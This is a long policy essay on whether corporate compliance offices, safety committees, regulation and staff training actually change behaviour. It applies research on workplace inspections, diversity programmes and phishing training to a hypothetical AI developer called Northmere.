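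If an internal office lowers a company's legal risk, the company has a reason to buy the cheapest one that will convince a judge. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec made this argument in 2003 in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. She pointed out that American law on the environment, securities, health care and several other subjects reduces or removes a company's liability if it can show it had "effective" internal compliance. She found little evidence that such programmes prevent misconduct, and a growing body of evidence that they don't. Courts can easily see that a company has a policy and a training course, but have much less information about whether either works. A company that spends ten times as much on a programme that works may therefore get no extra legal credit for it.

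After the attack on the hospital, Northmere's lawyers could show a judge the safety framework, the test reports and the advisory group's minutes. But the minutes also record that the group asked for a delay and the chief executive refused, which weakens the company's defence. A company that expects lawsuits may decide that its next advisory group should write less down. Legal pressure can therefore make internal arrangements less substantial, which is a problem for sceptics who would rely on that pressure.

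### Staff who promoted AI ethics

Interviews inside technology companies fit the sceptical account fairly well. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on making AI products fairer or less harmful. They found that product teams were usually friendly to these staff, who nevertheless rarely had the authority to require a change before a launch, or a budget to pay for one, and so had to persuade people. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team for getting in the way of a launch. Another interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" at work, and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

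The companies' measures of success also worked against their safety teams. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement described his team's job as proving that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful product alone than by slowing it down. He didn't think he saw anyone prove this while he was there. Reorganisations also gave his team three bosses in three months, which made it harder to keep the personal relationships that the work relied on.

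The risk of objecting therefore fell on individuals. Dave (a pseudonym) had started the ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who would notice a problem just before or after a launch and have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. Many interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

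The sample could be skewed in either direction. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Those who talked may have been unusually frustrated, or the people with the worst experiences may have been the least free to describe them. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. Six replies are weak evidence, but an influential team would probably be better known.

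The paper reporting these interviews came out in June 2023, a few months before Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy, and it mostly concerns fairness, not whether a model can break into computer systems. More recent interviews by McCormack and colleagues found similar confusion about who is responsible, but at companies that use AI. Neither set can show whether Anthropic's safety officer or OpenAI's advisory group faces the same obstacles in 2026.

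Ali and colleagues' interviewees broadly agreed that regulation would make executives take the work seriously, especially if it came with fines. Some also wanted it to set clear targets, because engineers who tried a tool for measuring fairness would ask whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. However, some interviewees worried that a single rule for every company could make things worse, for example by forcing all platforms to collect data on their users' race or sex.

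### What random inspections did

Workplace safety provides good evidence that outsiders can change what happens inside a company. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Random selection matters because inspectors often visit firms that have just had a serious accident, and injuries tend to fall after a bad year anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of inspections.

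Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected ones. They paired firms from the same industry and region, choosing the closest match in number of employees where they could. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make a firm keep fuller logs, which can make it look as though the inspection caused injuries. A regulator could misread AI incidents in the same way, since a developer may report more near misses after an inspection because it has started looking for them.

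Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year than the comparison firms, and 26% lower injury costs. The fall in injuries lasted at least five years. He put the saving in medical costs and lost earnings very roughly at $230,000 for each inspection. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business, but their estimate of the effect on sales was imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 9%.

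The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence only "moderate". Cal/OSHA had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it chose from, so they had to find comparable firms themselves. The department runs OSHA, the federal inspection agency, so it had no obvious reason to play down a result that favours inspections.

The same researchers later studied a true lottery for inspections, covering 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% over four years, narrowly missing the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, reported a larger fall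 of 9% over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. Part of the gap may arise because Arnold Ventures' figure doesn't adjust for workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later anyway, which makes inspections look less effective than they were. Inspections probably reduce serious injuries, but the effect could be quite modest.

It is harder to know what an AI inspector could achieve. An inspector can see that a factory saw has no guard, but might need weeks to find a dangerous gap in Northmere's tests. A modest fall in common injuries is also weak evidence that inspections would prevent a rare disaster. And the researchers didn't test what safety officers achieve when an inspection is unlikely, so their results are much stronger evidence that outside pressure works than that internal arrangements are useless without it.

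Levine also warned Congress about judging voluntary schemes by their members' safety records. Workplaces in one federal voluntary programme reported injury rates far below their industry's average, but they needed a low rate to join. Similarly, if companies that sign the White House accord have fewer incidents than those that don't, this could be because careful companies found it easier to sign.

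### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure than on inspection. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The framework must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out.

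Northmere would therefore have to publish something about how it ensures the tests happen. But SB 53 doesn't require it to have a safety officer, give its advisory group a veto or keep the risk below any particular level. Northmere could also weaken its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Edelman's worry applies because the state judges each company largely by the company's own account of what compliance involves.

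Other parts of the law are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. Companies must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Only the attorney general can seek fines. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the smallest revenue at which the main duties apply, so a fine might well be cheaper for Northmere than a two-month delay. Several violations, or the publicity around one, could cost it much more.

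The law's protection for whistleblowers would have mattered to someone in Dave's position. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the authorities or an appropriate manager, on reasonable grounds, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

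Northmere's head of testing would clearly qualify. The junior engineer who noticed the untested tool probably wouldn't, because assessing risk isn't part of her job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she had reasonable cause to believe Northmere was breaking the law, but she might not know whether it was.

The best evidence for outside pressure concerns routine inspections, which California's SB 53 doesn't set up for AI. The EU comes closer, since its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself.

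### What directors owe shareholders

Shareholders can apply pressure through Delaware law, since Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both incorporated there. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Later decisions made directors liable only if they utterly failed to set one up or consciously ignored the one they had, and shareholders rarely win such cases.

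*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had food safety manuals and government inspections, and its managers had received worrying test results. But a shareholder sued, alleging that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because food safety was critical to a company that sold only ice cream, and the directors needed some way of monitoring it themselves.

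At Northmere, the ability to break into computer systems could plausibly be the same kind of risk as listeria. A board that never asked about it would be in legal danger. Directors who received the test report, discussed it and let the launch go ahead would be much safer, because courts seldom second-guess an informed business decision. The duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to listen to the head of testing but a much weaker one to delay the release. It also applies most clearly when a company breaks the law, so SB 53 may strengthen it by making it illegal for a company to breach its own framework.

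Since a 2023 court decision about McDonald's, officers of Delaware companies have had a similar duty, which includes telling their superiors or the board about warning signs in their own area. A safety officer who deliberately withheld a bad test result could therefore be personally liable.

Sceptics will notice that a board could easily respond by setting up a committee and keeping tidy minutes. Since 2025, Delaware has largely limited shareholders' requests for company records to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which a careful company writes knowing that a judge may read them. Any damages from such a shareholder suit normally go to the company, so the hospital's patients would need a different claim to be compensated.

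### When the office starts to matter

An office that a company creates for appearance still employs people, who may start doing the job. Edelman herself found an example in a 1999 study with Stephen Petterson. According to Kalev and colleagues' summary, equal opportunity departments didn't make workforces more diverse on their own, but they expanded recruitment programmes that did. A safety officer without a veto could have a similar indirect effect at Northmere by getting the company to hire more testers, who would make the next danger harder to miss.

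Offices can also outlast the pressure that created them. The sociologists Dobbin and Sutton studied 279 organisations and found that changes in employment law led them to create departments for safety, benefits and discrimination. Middle managers later stopped connecting these departments with the law and justified them as good for business. This could help a safety office survive a change of government, but managers who value the office because it saves money may object when it asks for a two-month delay.

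Regulators also need somebody inside the company to deal with. SB 53's deadline for reporting incidents does little good unless someone at Northmere recognises an incident and knows that the company must report it to the state. The sociologists Garry Gray and Susan Silbey observed how people in several organisations dealt with safety rules, and found that they saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle depending on their expertise, their authority and how continuous their relationship with the regulator was. Gray and Silbey didn't test whether an inspector would learn more from a permanent safety officer than from whichever manager was available, but their findings suggest it.

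Sceptics can accept most of this but point out that equal opportunity departments grew up under a law that let employees sue. Researchers have separately studied whether lawsuits and government reviews made workforces more diverse. Some AI companies have withdrawn safety pledges that no law required. Without such a law, a safety officer who has no veto would have to rely on her colleagues' goodwill, much as Dave did before he left.

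## How long the effects of training last

A safety officer who relies on her colleagues' goodwill might try to build it by sending them on a course. Suppose Northmere's officer does this in January. The engineers and managers spend a day learning how criminals misuse models, do well in the quiz at the end and tell the trainer the course was very useful. In September, a product team wants to attach a new tool to a model just before its launch. The course helps at that point only if someone on the team still acts differently because of it.

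### Four outcomes that studies often mix

Researchers who evaluate a course can measure four different things:

- knowledge, such as whether an engineer can explain how an attacker would use the tool
- attitudes, such as whether she thinks the danger could justify a delay
- individual behaviour, such as whether she asks the testers to try the model with the tool attached
- results for the organisation, such as whether Northmere releases fewer dangerous models

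A course can improve an engineer's knowledge without changing her behaviour, or change her behaviour without improving the result. She may know exactly how an attack works but assume that someone else has checked for it. Or she may ask for a test, and her manager may say there is no time.

Knowledge and attitudes are also much easier to measure than behaviour, because a trainer can hand out a questionnaire before anyone leaves the room. Many studies stop there, or count what people say they intend to do as behaviour. An engineer who ticks "I would report an untested tool" may well mean it, but she hasn't yet had to report one when doing so would annoy her manager.

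### Knowledge and attitudes

The largest body of evidence concerns diversity training. *A Meta-Analytical Integration of Over 40 Years of Research on Diversity Training* (Bezrukova, Spell and colleagues, 2016) combined 260 samples with 29,407 people in total. It put every result on a common scale, which compares the change after training with the ordinary differences between people. On this scale, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Training had an average effect of 0.57 on knowledge, 0.48 on behaviour and 0.30 on attitudes.

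Bezrukova and colleagues then compared studies that tested people soon after the course with studies that waited longer. For each extra month, the effect on attitudes was 0.009 smaller and the effect on behaviour 0.015 smaller, though the evidence for the fall in behaviour was weak. The effect on knowledge was 0.03 larger. They suggest that everyday reminders, such as a news story about another culture, refresh what people learned, but that the same news can push their attitudes back to where they were before.

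The figure for knowledge is hard to take literally, because it would mean that the effect grew from 0.57 to more than 0.9 in a year without further teaching. The comparison is mostly between different studies, not between the same people at two dates, so a more likely explanation is that the studies that tested people later covered better courses. The figure is also weak evidence about the long run, because the average study measured outcomes less than a month after the course.

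Northmere's one-day course would probably do worse than these averages. The median course lasted 28 hours, and 198 of the studies used students, who don't face launch deadlines. Studies with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished. When Bezrukova and colleagues adjusted for such missing studies, the overall effect fell from 0.38 to 0.20. They doubt that the problem is this serious, because the unpublished studies they found had slightly larger effects than the published ones.

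Some changes disappear within days. *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016) tested nine short exercises on 6,321 people. The exercises aimed to weaken implicit preferences, the quick associations that people can have without agreeing with them. All nine, including a sham exercise, appeared to work immediately. None had any effect when the researchers tested people again several hours to several days later.

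A full day of training did somewhat better with American police officers. Lai and Lisnek (2023), in *The Impact of Implicit-Bias-Oriented Diversity Training on Police Officers’ Beliefs*, surveyed 3,764 officers before and after a course on unconscious bias. Immediately afterwards, the officers knew more about bias, were more concerned about it and intended to do more to counter it. A month later they still knew more, but their concern had returned to its earlier level. Young (2023), in *Implicit bias training has little effect on police officers' behaviour*, reports that they also said they used the recommended techniques less often than before the course.

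The officers didn't necessarily behave worse. The course may have taught them what using the techniques properly involves, so they judged themselves more strictly. Similarly, an engineer who learns what a thorough safety test looks like might give herself a lower mark than before, even though her work has improved.

The one-month result is also much less certain than one would expect from a study of 3,764 officers. Young points out that only 53 of them completed all three surveys, and that the researchers had just 300 usable surveys from the one-month stage. The finding that concern fades is plausible because it matches the diversity studies, but this study adds only a little evidence for it.

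### What people do after a course

*Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* evaluated a similar one-day course in New York. It relied less on what officers said about themselves, because it used police records of enforcement as well as surveys of officers and supervisors. The department trained its commands in stages between May 2018 and April 2019, so the evaluation could compare officers who had taken the course with officers still waiting for it. It found no statistically significant effect on how enforcement against Black or Hispanic suspects compared with enforcement against white suspects, though the course could have had an effect too small to detect.

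*The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar test on office workers. A large global organisation invited 10,983 employees to take an hour-long online course, and 3,016 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned some to a course on stereotypes and the rest to a similar-looking course on listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak.

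At the end of the hour, employees who had taken the course on stereotypes expressed more support for women at work and stronger intentions to include them. Both effects were small, about 0.15 on the scale above. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the employees may simply have given the answers they had just learned.

The organisation then gave everyone three chances to act, without mentioning the course. Three weeks after enrolment closed, it invited staff to choose colleagues to mentor over coffee. At six weeks, it asked them to nominate colleagues for an award. At 14 weeks, it emailed to ask whether they would spend 15 minutes on the phone with a new recruit. The email described the recruit as either a man or a woman, chosen at random. Overall, the course had no significant effect on how staff treated women on any of the three occasions.

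Some groups did change. For every five American women who took the course, about one more woman received an invitation to coffee. Most of this increase came from women using the scheme to meet senior colleagues, so the course seems to have encouraged them to help themselves. Ethnic minority employees in the United States also nominated more minority colleagues for the award. With this many groups and measures, one or two of these results could be due to chance.

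More generally, attitudes changed most in groups that had been less supportive of women, while behaviour changed most in groups that had already been more supportive. At Northmere, the course might lead an impatient product manager to give better answers on a survey, and encourage an engineer who was already worried to speak up. Supporters of training would have some reason to be pleased, since the engineer is the person they most want to hear from, but the manager would still set the launch date.

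Studies in healthcare look more encouraging. *Competence development among healthcare professionals through an online diversity training*, a review of 23 studies published between 2018 and 2024, reports that almost all found gains in knowledge, attitudes and behaviour, and three found no effect. Some of this evidence is participants' own reports of better skills, and the police study shows why such reports can mislead. Still, a nurse may be able to practise a new skill on her next shift, whereas an engineer might wait months for a dangerous release to apply one.

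### Fake attacks on hospital staff

Employers can test the effects of security training more directly than by asking staff to describe their own behaviour. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a dangerous link or giving away a password. An employer can send its staff a harmless imitation and count who clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing tests at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The 19,789 employees were randomly assigned to five groups. In four groups, anybody who clicked on a fake link saw a training page. In the fifth, they saw only an error message. On average, the share of employees who clicked was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups.

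The choice of email made a much bigger difference. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but almost 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. A company could send the holiday message in January and the password message in June, and see its click rate fall sharply without training anyone. A study therefore needs a group that receives no training, but many companies judge their courses by this kind of before-and-after comparison.

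The effect was probably small partly because most people barely looked at the lesson. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. They had clicked on the email while trying to do something else, and presumably went back to it. Boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to be the reason, because people were about as likely to finish their first lesson as a later one.

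The type of lesson may matter too. Among people who were given interactive lessons with questions, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later fake email than those who hadn't. (The odds are the share who click divided by the share who don't.) People who finished a plain page of advice had no such advantage, which suggests that the questions taught people something, and that the difference is not only because more careful people might be more likely to finish a lesson.

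UC San Diego Health also required a yearly online course, with videos and quizzes about phishing and other threats. If the course worked and then wore off, people who had just taken it should have clicked on phishing links less often than people who took it long ago. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference. A permanent effect could also explain this result, since people with overdue training had taken the course at some point too. But that seems unlikely, because in earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, gains on security tests had disappeared after four or five months, and in one case after a single month.

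These tests seem to contradict the finding that knowledge from diversity courses lasts. Part of the explanation may be that some of the security tests asked people to tell real emails from fake ones, which is closer to a skill than to factual knowledge. An engineer might remember for years that attackers can misuse software tools but lose the habit of asking which tools a model will have, and Northmere needs that habit more than the knowledge.

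An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain and colleagues, 2021), found no benefit from training in data from about 14,000 employees over 15 months. Among those who could see a training page after clicking, 801 fell for two or more fake emails, compared with 647 among those who received no training. The lesson was optional, and the researchers did not test a compulsory one. According to Ho and colleagues, a later study by Lain's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training helped slightly, but that an email that only warned of consequences for future mistakes worked just as well.

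Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that the danger exists. Reminders are easy to repeat, and organisations can give them when people need them. Northmere could add a question to its release form asking whether anyone has tested the model with every tool it will have at launch, rather than rely on its engineers to remember January's course.

### Why compulsory courses can provoke resistance

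Northmere would also have to decide whether to make the course compulsory. Dobbin and Kalev argue in *Why Diversity Programs Fail* (2016) that compulsory training can backfire. People who feel that someone is trying to control their opinions may reject the message to assert their independence. People who choose to attend can tell themselves that they already care about the subject, and then act accordingly.

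Dobbin and Kalev followed American companies for five years after they introduced diversity training for managers. Where the training was compulsory, the share of Black women in management fell by an average of 9%, and several other groups made no gains. After voluntary training, the shares of Black men, Hispanic men and Asian Americans in management rose by 9% to 13%. An earlier study of 708 workplaces by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly also found little sign that diversity training made management more diverse.

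These results cover whole organisations over a long period, which few other studies of training do. But the companies chose their own programmes. A company that has just lost a discrimination case might be more likely to make its training compulsory, and might also have more trouble promoting Black women for reasons unrelated to the training.

Bezrukova and colleagues found that compulsory courses had a larger effect on behaviour than voluntary ones, at 0.63 compared with 0.42. Participants seemed to like compulsory courses less, although only two samples measured how much they liked them.

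Both findings could be right, because they concern different outcomes. Bezrukova and colleagues' measure of behaviour includes people's intentions and self-rated skills, mostly recorded soon after the course. Dobbin and Kalev counted who held management jobs five years later. Managers could learn to handle conflict better and still promote the people they would have promoted anyway. Chang and colleagues found no backlash, but everyone in their study had volunteered.

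A course on AI misuse would probably cause less resentment than one on prejudice, because it doesn't suggest that the people taking it are bad. The product manager might still resent it if he thinks its real purpose is to slow him down. If the course is voluntary, he can also skip it. Only about 27% of the employees invited by Chang's partner organisation joined the study, even though the organisation had strongly encouraged them and booked each of them an appointment by default. I would make a short course compulsory for the people who can delay a release, and spend most of the effort on what happens after the course.

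### Training for dangerous work

Workplace safety courses are a closer comparison with AI safety than diversity courses are, because they try to prevent accidents. In *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Training*, Robson and colleagues (2012) examined 22 randomised trials. They found strong evidence that training improves workers' behaviour, such as their use of protective equipment, but too little evidence to conclude that it reduces injuries or illness.

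This gap doesn't show that training fails to prevent injuries. Serious injuries are rare, so a trial needs many workers or a long follow-up to detect a change in how often they happen.

An older review, *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods* (Burke and colleagues, 2006), reported more favourable results. It combined 95 studies with 20,991 participants and found that more engaging courses, in which workers practised a task and received feedback, increased knowledge and reduced accidents and injuries more than lectures or pamphlets did. Many of the studies did not assign workers at random, so this is weaker evidence about cause than Robson's trials. It does fit the hospital results, where only the interactive lessons seemed to help.

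Ho and colleagues mention similarly suggestive data from 7,089 Korean organisations in their review. Organisations that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. However, organisations that train their staff thoroughly probably also buy better software and hire better security staff, so it's hard to know how much of the difference is due to training.

### The exam that seemed to change advisers for years

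The best evidence that training can have a lasting effect on behaviour comes from finance. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can Ethics Be Taught?*, studied a qualifying exam for American investment advisers. In 2010 the exam began to give less weight to rules and ethics and more to technical material, so advisers who took it earlier had prepared for a test with much more ethics in it.

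The researchers compared advisers who worked for the same employer, in the same place and in the same year, but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the version with more on rules and ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave employers during scandals. These results come from official records of what advisers did at work, well after they had finished studying.

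The advisers did not receive their version of the exam at random, so those who qualified before 2010 might differ from those who qualified later, for example because they entered finance before the crisis of 2007–08 had fully played out. Comparing colleagues in the same office deals with some of these differences. The researchers also checked whether the new exam had attracted a different sort of person, and concluded that this did not explain the result. This is one study of one exam, and because few advisers misbehave in any given year, a quarter less misconduct is a modest number of cases.

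If the effect is real, one possible reason the exam achieved more than the hospital's courses is that advisers put in more effort. An adviser may study for weeks because she can't do the job until she passes, while many hospital employees closed the training page immediately. Having a test is not enough by itself, since the hospital's yearly course also included quizzes, but nobody's career depended on passing them.

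Timing could also matter. Many people take a qualifying exam early in their careers, before they have learned from colleagues which rules they can safely ignore. An experienced product manager at Northmere has already shipped several models and seen nothing go wrong, and that experience may outweigh what he learns in a course. It might be easier to teach new engineers in their first month, when they are still learning how the company does things.

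Advisers also work under rules that other people enforce. An adviser who trades without a client's permission knows that she is breaking a rule and could lose her right to practise. Ethics training can make people less willing to break a clear rule, but it may help much less where no clear rule exists, as with Northmere's test results.

### What this means for AI companies

No published study appears to have measured whether a course on AI safety or responsible AI changed what employees did months later. AI companies have to rely on research on other courses, and very little of it covers more than a year. Lai and Lisnek stopped measuring after a month, Chang and colleagues after about 20 weeks, and Ho and colleagues after eight months. Lain's 15-month study found no benefit. Dobbin and Kalev looked at outcomes five years later but could not control which companies chose which courses. The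 main evidence that training can change individuals for years therefore comes from the investment advisers.

Northmere could reasonably expect its staff to remember the main facts from the course for some months, especially with reminders, but to lose their enthusiasm within weeks. A single session will probably change behaviour only slightly, and mostly among people who already wanted to act. There is no good evidence that such a course would make releases safer on its own.

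Training courses seem to work better when they are combined with other measures. In Bezrukova and colleagues' review, diversity training had an effect of 0.86 on behaviour when companies or universities combined it with other diversity measures, compared with 0.42 when they ran it alone. Only 13 samples tested the combination, and an organisation that takes several measures may be more committed from the start. Lai reached a similar view after studying the police. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Commonly used police diversity training unlikely to change officers’ behavior, study finds* (2023), he wants managers to reinforce the lessons and take them into account when they judge an officer's performance. At Northmere, someone would still have to be responsible for arranging the reminders, running the practice sessions and persuading managers to care about them.

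The company could also copy the phishing tests. A few months after the course, the safety officer might add an untested tool to the plan for a practice release and count how many teams notice and report it. She should compare teams that took the course with teams still waiting for it, because some planted mistakes will be much easier to spot than others. But this would need far more people than most AI companies could spare. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,700 employees in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. If Northmere had 300 employees, it would have to run the test with other companies, including some competitors.

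## Whether officers, committees and plans change results

Hiring a safety officer to run these tests would use money that Northmere could spend on more courses. The board might reasonably ask whether her post would change how the company releases models, or mostly add to its paperwork. Frontier developers are too few and too new to answer this from their own records, so most of the evidence comes from workplace diversity programmes.

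### Seven programmes in 708 workplaces

Kalev and colleagues asked HR managers at the 708 workplaces in their study about seven programmes. Three of these made somebody responsible for diversity. Under an affirmative action plan, the employer reviews its workforce every year and sets goals and dates for hiring and promoting women and minorities. A diversity committee brings together people from several departments to find problems and monitor progress. Full-time diversity staff do similar work.

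Two other programmes, training and rating managers on their diversity record, are meant to correct managers' judgement. The last two, networking groups and mentoring, are meant to give women and minorities the contacts that white men often already have. By 2002, 63% of the workplaces had a plan, which the government required of its contractors, and 39% offered training. Only 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff.

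Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself, before and after it adopted a programme. Comparing workplaces with and without a committee would have been misleading, because an employer that cares about diversity may set up a committee and also promote more women for other reasons. The researchers also allowed for changes that affected every workplace in the same year, and adjusted for the other programmes, the number of management jobs, the local workforce and many other factors.

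The table shows the change in the odds that a manager came from each group, averaged over the years a programme ran. A dash marks a change too small to distinguish from chance.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
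| Ratings of managers | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking groups | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |

(The 7% fall after training is the published figure, although the coefficient behind it works out at slightly over 6%.)

The only measures followed by gains for all three groups were setting up a committee and appointing full-time staff. Mentoring helped Black women almost as much as a committee did, but had no detectable effect for anyone else.

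These results only partly support the case for a single named owner. Full-time staff helped, as Max Weber would have expected. But committees, whose members usually have other jobs, did about as well for Black men and better for women. Unlike a general message that diversity matters, a committee requires particular people to turn up and report what they have done. At Northmere, a monthly meeting of the heads of research, product and security might achieve as much as a safety officer, without new staff.

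Plans had less effect. Black women gained after employers in service industries adopted them but lost ground in manufacturing. Other research is also mixed. *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* (Roberson, King and Hebl, 2020) describes a 1985 analysis of more than 19,000 government reviews of contractors. Goals with timetables were the strongest predictor of a more diverse workforce, even though employers fell far short of the goals. But Kalev and colleagues cite a study of 89 Californian state agencies in which those with affirmative action programmes integrated their jobs more slowly, perhaps because they had started ahead.

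### What a 27% rise in the odds amounts to

Each figure in the table comes from a coefficient on a logarithmic scale. The coefficient for committees and Black women is 0.242, and raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives 1.27. This means that after an employer sets up a committee, the odds for Black women are 1.27 times what they would otherwise have been.

On average, Black women held 1.4% of management jobs in workplaces that were about to set up a committee, which is equivalent to odds of 0.0142 (1.4 / 98.6). Multiplying those odds by 1.27 gives about 0.0181, which is equivalent to a share of about 1.8% (0.0181 / 1.0181).

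The average workplace in the study had around 700 employees and fewer than 90 managers, so this would be about a third of one job. The odds for white women rose less, by 19%, but their share of management jobs grew from 23% to about 26%, which is nearly three jobs in the same workplace. A percentage change in the odds can therefore make a small gain look large when a group starts with very few jobs.

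Kalev and colleagues could detect the gain for Black women because they had 16,265 yearly records. Most employers could not have seen it in their own figures, where a single resignation would hide it.

### When training did better

Kalev and colleagues tested whether diversity training worked better in workplaces that also had a diversity plan, committee or full-time staff. It did for white women. Their odds of being managers rose by about 7% after training where somebody was responsible for diversity, and fell by about 6% where nobody was. The fall could be due to chance, but the difference between the two results is hard to explain that way. The differences for Black women and Black men were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

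The other programmes showed a similar pattern. Where someone was responsible for diversity, mentoring did much more for Black women, ratings did more for white women, and networking groups did less harm to Black men. In total, four of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would usually produce one at most, so the general pattern is more convincing than any single result.

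Greater effort by employers with several programmes seems to explain only part of the results. White women gained more when employers had more programmes, but the number made no clear difference for Black men, and for Black women it mattered only when an employer had at least three. For Black men and women, the type of programme seems to have mattered more than the number.

Later research suggests that the poor result for training doesn't apply to every kind of course. In *Retooling Career Systems to Fight Workplace Bias*, Kalev and Dobbin (2024) used data up to 2015 to compare two kinds of course for managers. After courses on the law and avoiding lawsuits, the share of managers who were Black women fell by 14%, and the share who were white women fell by 12%. After courses on listening to people and managing a mixed team, the share rose by 10% for Black men, 14% for Hispanic men and 8% for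 Asian American men. They observed these effects for an average of seven years.

The earlier average may well have combined courses that helped with courses that did harm. Three-quarters of the employers that trained managers used legal training, so the harmful courses would have outnumbered the helpful ones. However, even legal training could strengthen the effect of a committee or a diversity manager. If this applies to AI, Northmere should be wary of a course that mainly teaches managers how to avoid a fine under SB 53, especially if nobody is responsible for what they do after the course.

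### Government reviews and lawsuits

Outside pressure also changed who worked in management. After the government reviewed a contractor's affirmative action, the odds of being a manager rose by about 8% for white women and Black men. After a discrimination lawsuit, they rose by 15% for white women, 4% for Black women and 3% for Black men. These gains are separate from those that followed the seven programmes, so they were not simply the result of companies setting up committees in response to lawsuits.

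Winning a government contract, which exposes an employer to reviews, did not by itself make management more diverse, but it changed what happened after training. At workplaces without a contract, the odds of being a manager fell after training by 9% for white women and 11% for Black women. At workplaces with one, they rose by 11% for white women and 9% for Black men.

Appointing full-time staff raised the odds by 23% for Black women and 27% for Black men where the employer had no government contract, but by only 8% and 10% where it had one. These results don't fit a sceptical reading of the previous finding, that internal measures work only when outsiders might check them. Perhaps an officer adds less when government rules already make managers pay attention.

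This is still weak evidence about an officer in a company that faces no outside pressure. Most employers with full-time diversity staff had a contract, so the larger figures are based on relatively few workplaces. Employees could also sue nearly every employer in the study under civil rights law, whether or not it had a contract.

### Whether the programmes caused the gains

The employers chose their own programmes. Comparing a workplace with itself over time removes the effect of anything permanent about it, such as its industry or a long-standing commitment to diversity, but not the effect of anything else that changed when the programme began. For example, a new chief executive might set up a committee in her first month and also insist on promoting more women.

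Kalev and colleagues tried to rule this out by checking whether management had already begun to change two or three years before a programme started, and mostly found that it hadn't. They also repeated the analysis using only employers that adopted the programme at some point, with similar results. These findings make it less likely that the programmes merely accompanied a change that was already under way. However, neither check could separate the effect of a committee from that of a new chief executive who arrived in the same year.

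The dates are another weakness, because the HR managers sometimes had to recall events from decades earlier, but in pilot interviews they routinely took out manuals that listed when policies had begun. Kalev and colleagues excluded 102 workplaces where a key date was missing, and the main results held when they used only the years from 1990. Random mistakes about dates would usually make a programme look less effective than it was, because some of the years after it began would be counted as years before it.

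How long the gains last is less clear. Each figure is an average over the years a programme ran, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew or faded. Because few employers ended a programme, the study also can't show what remains after a company abolishes a committee or dismisses its diversity staff. That would matter a lot at Northmere if a safety officer's post might not survive a bad financial year.

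The later papers by Dobbin and Kalev don't fully settle these doubts, since they draw on much of the same survey. Roberson and colleagues, a separate team, agree that people or committees dedicated to reducing inequality seem to work better than relying on managers, but they base much of this conclusion on the same two analyses.

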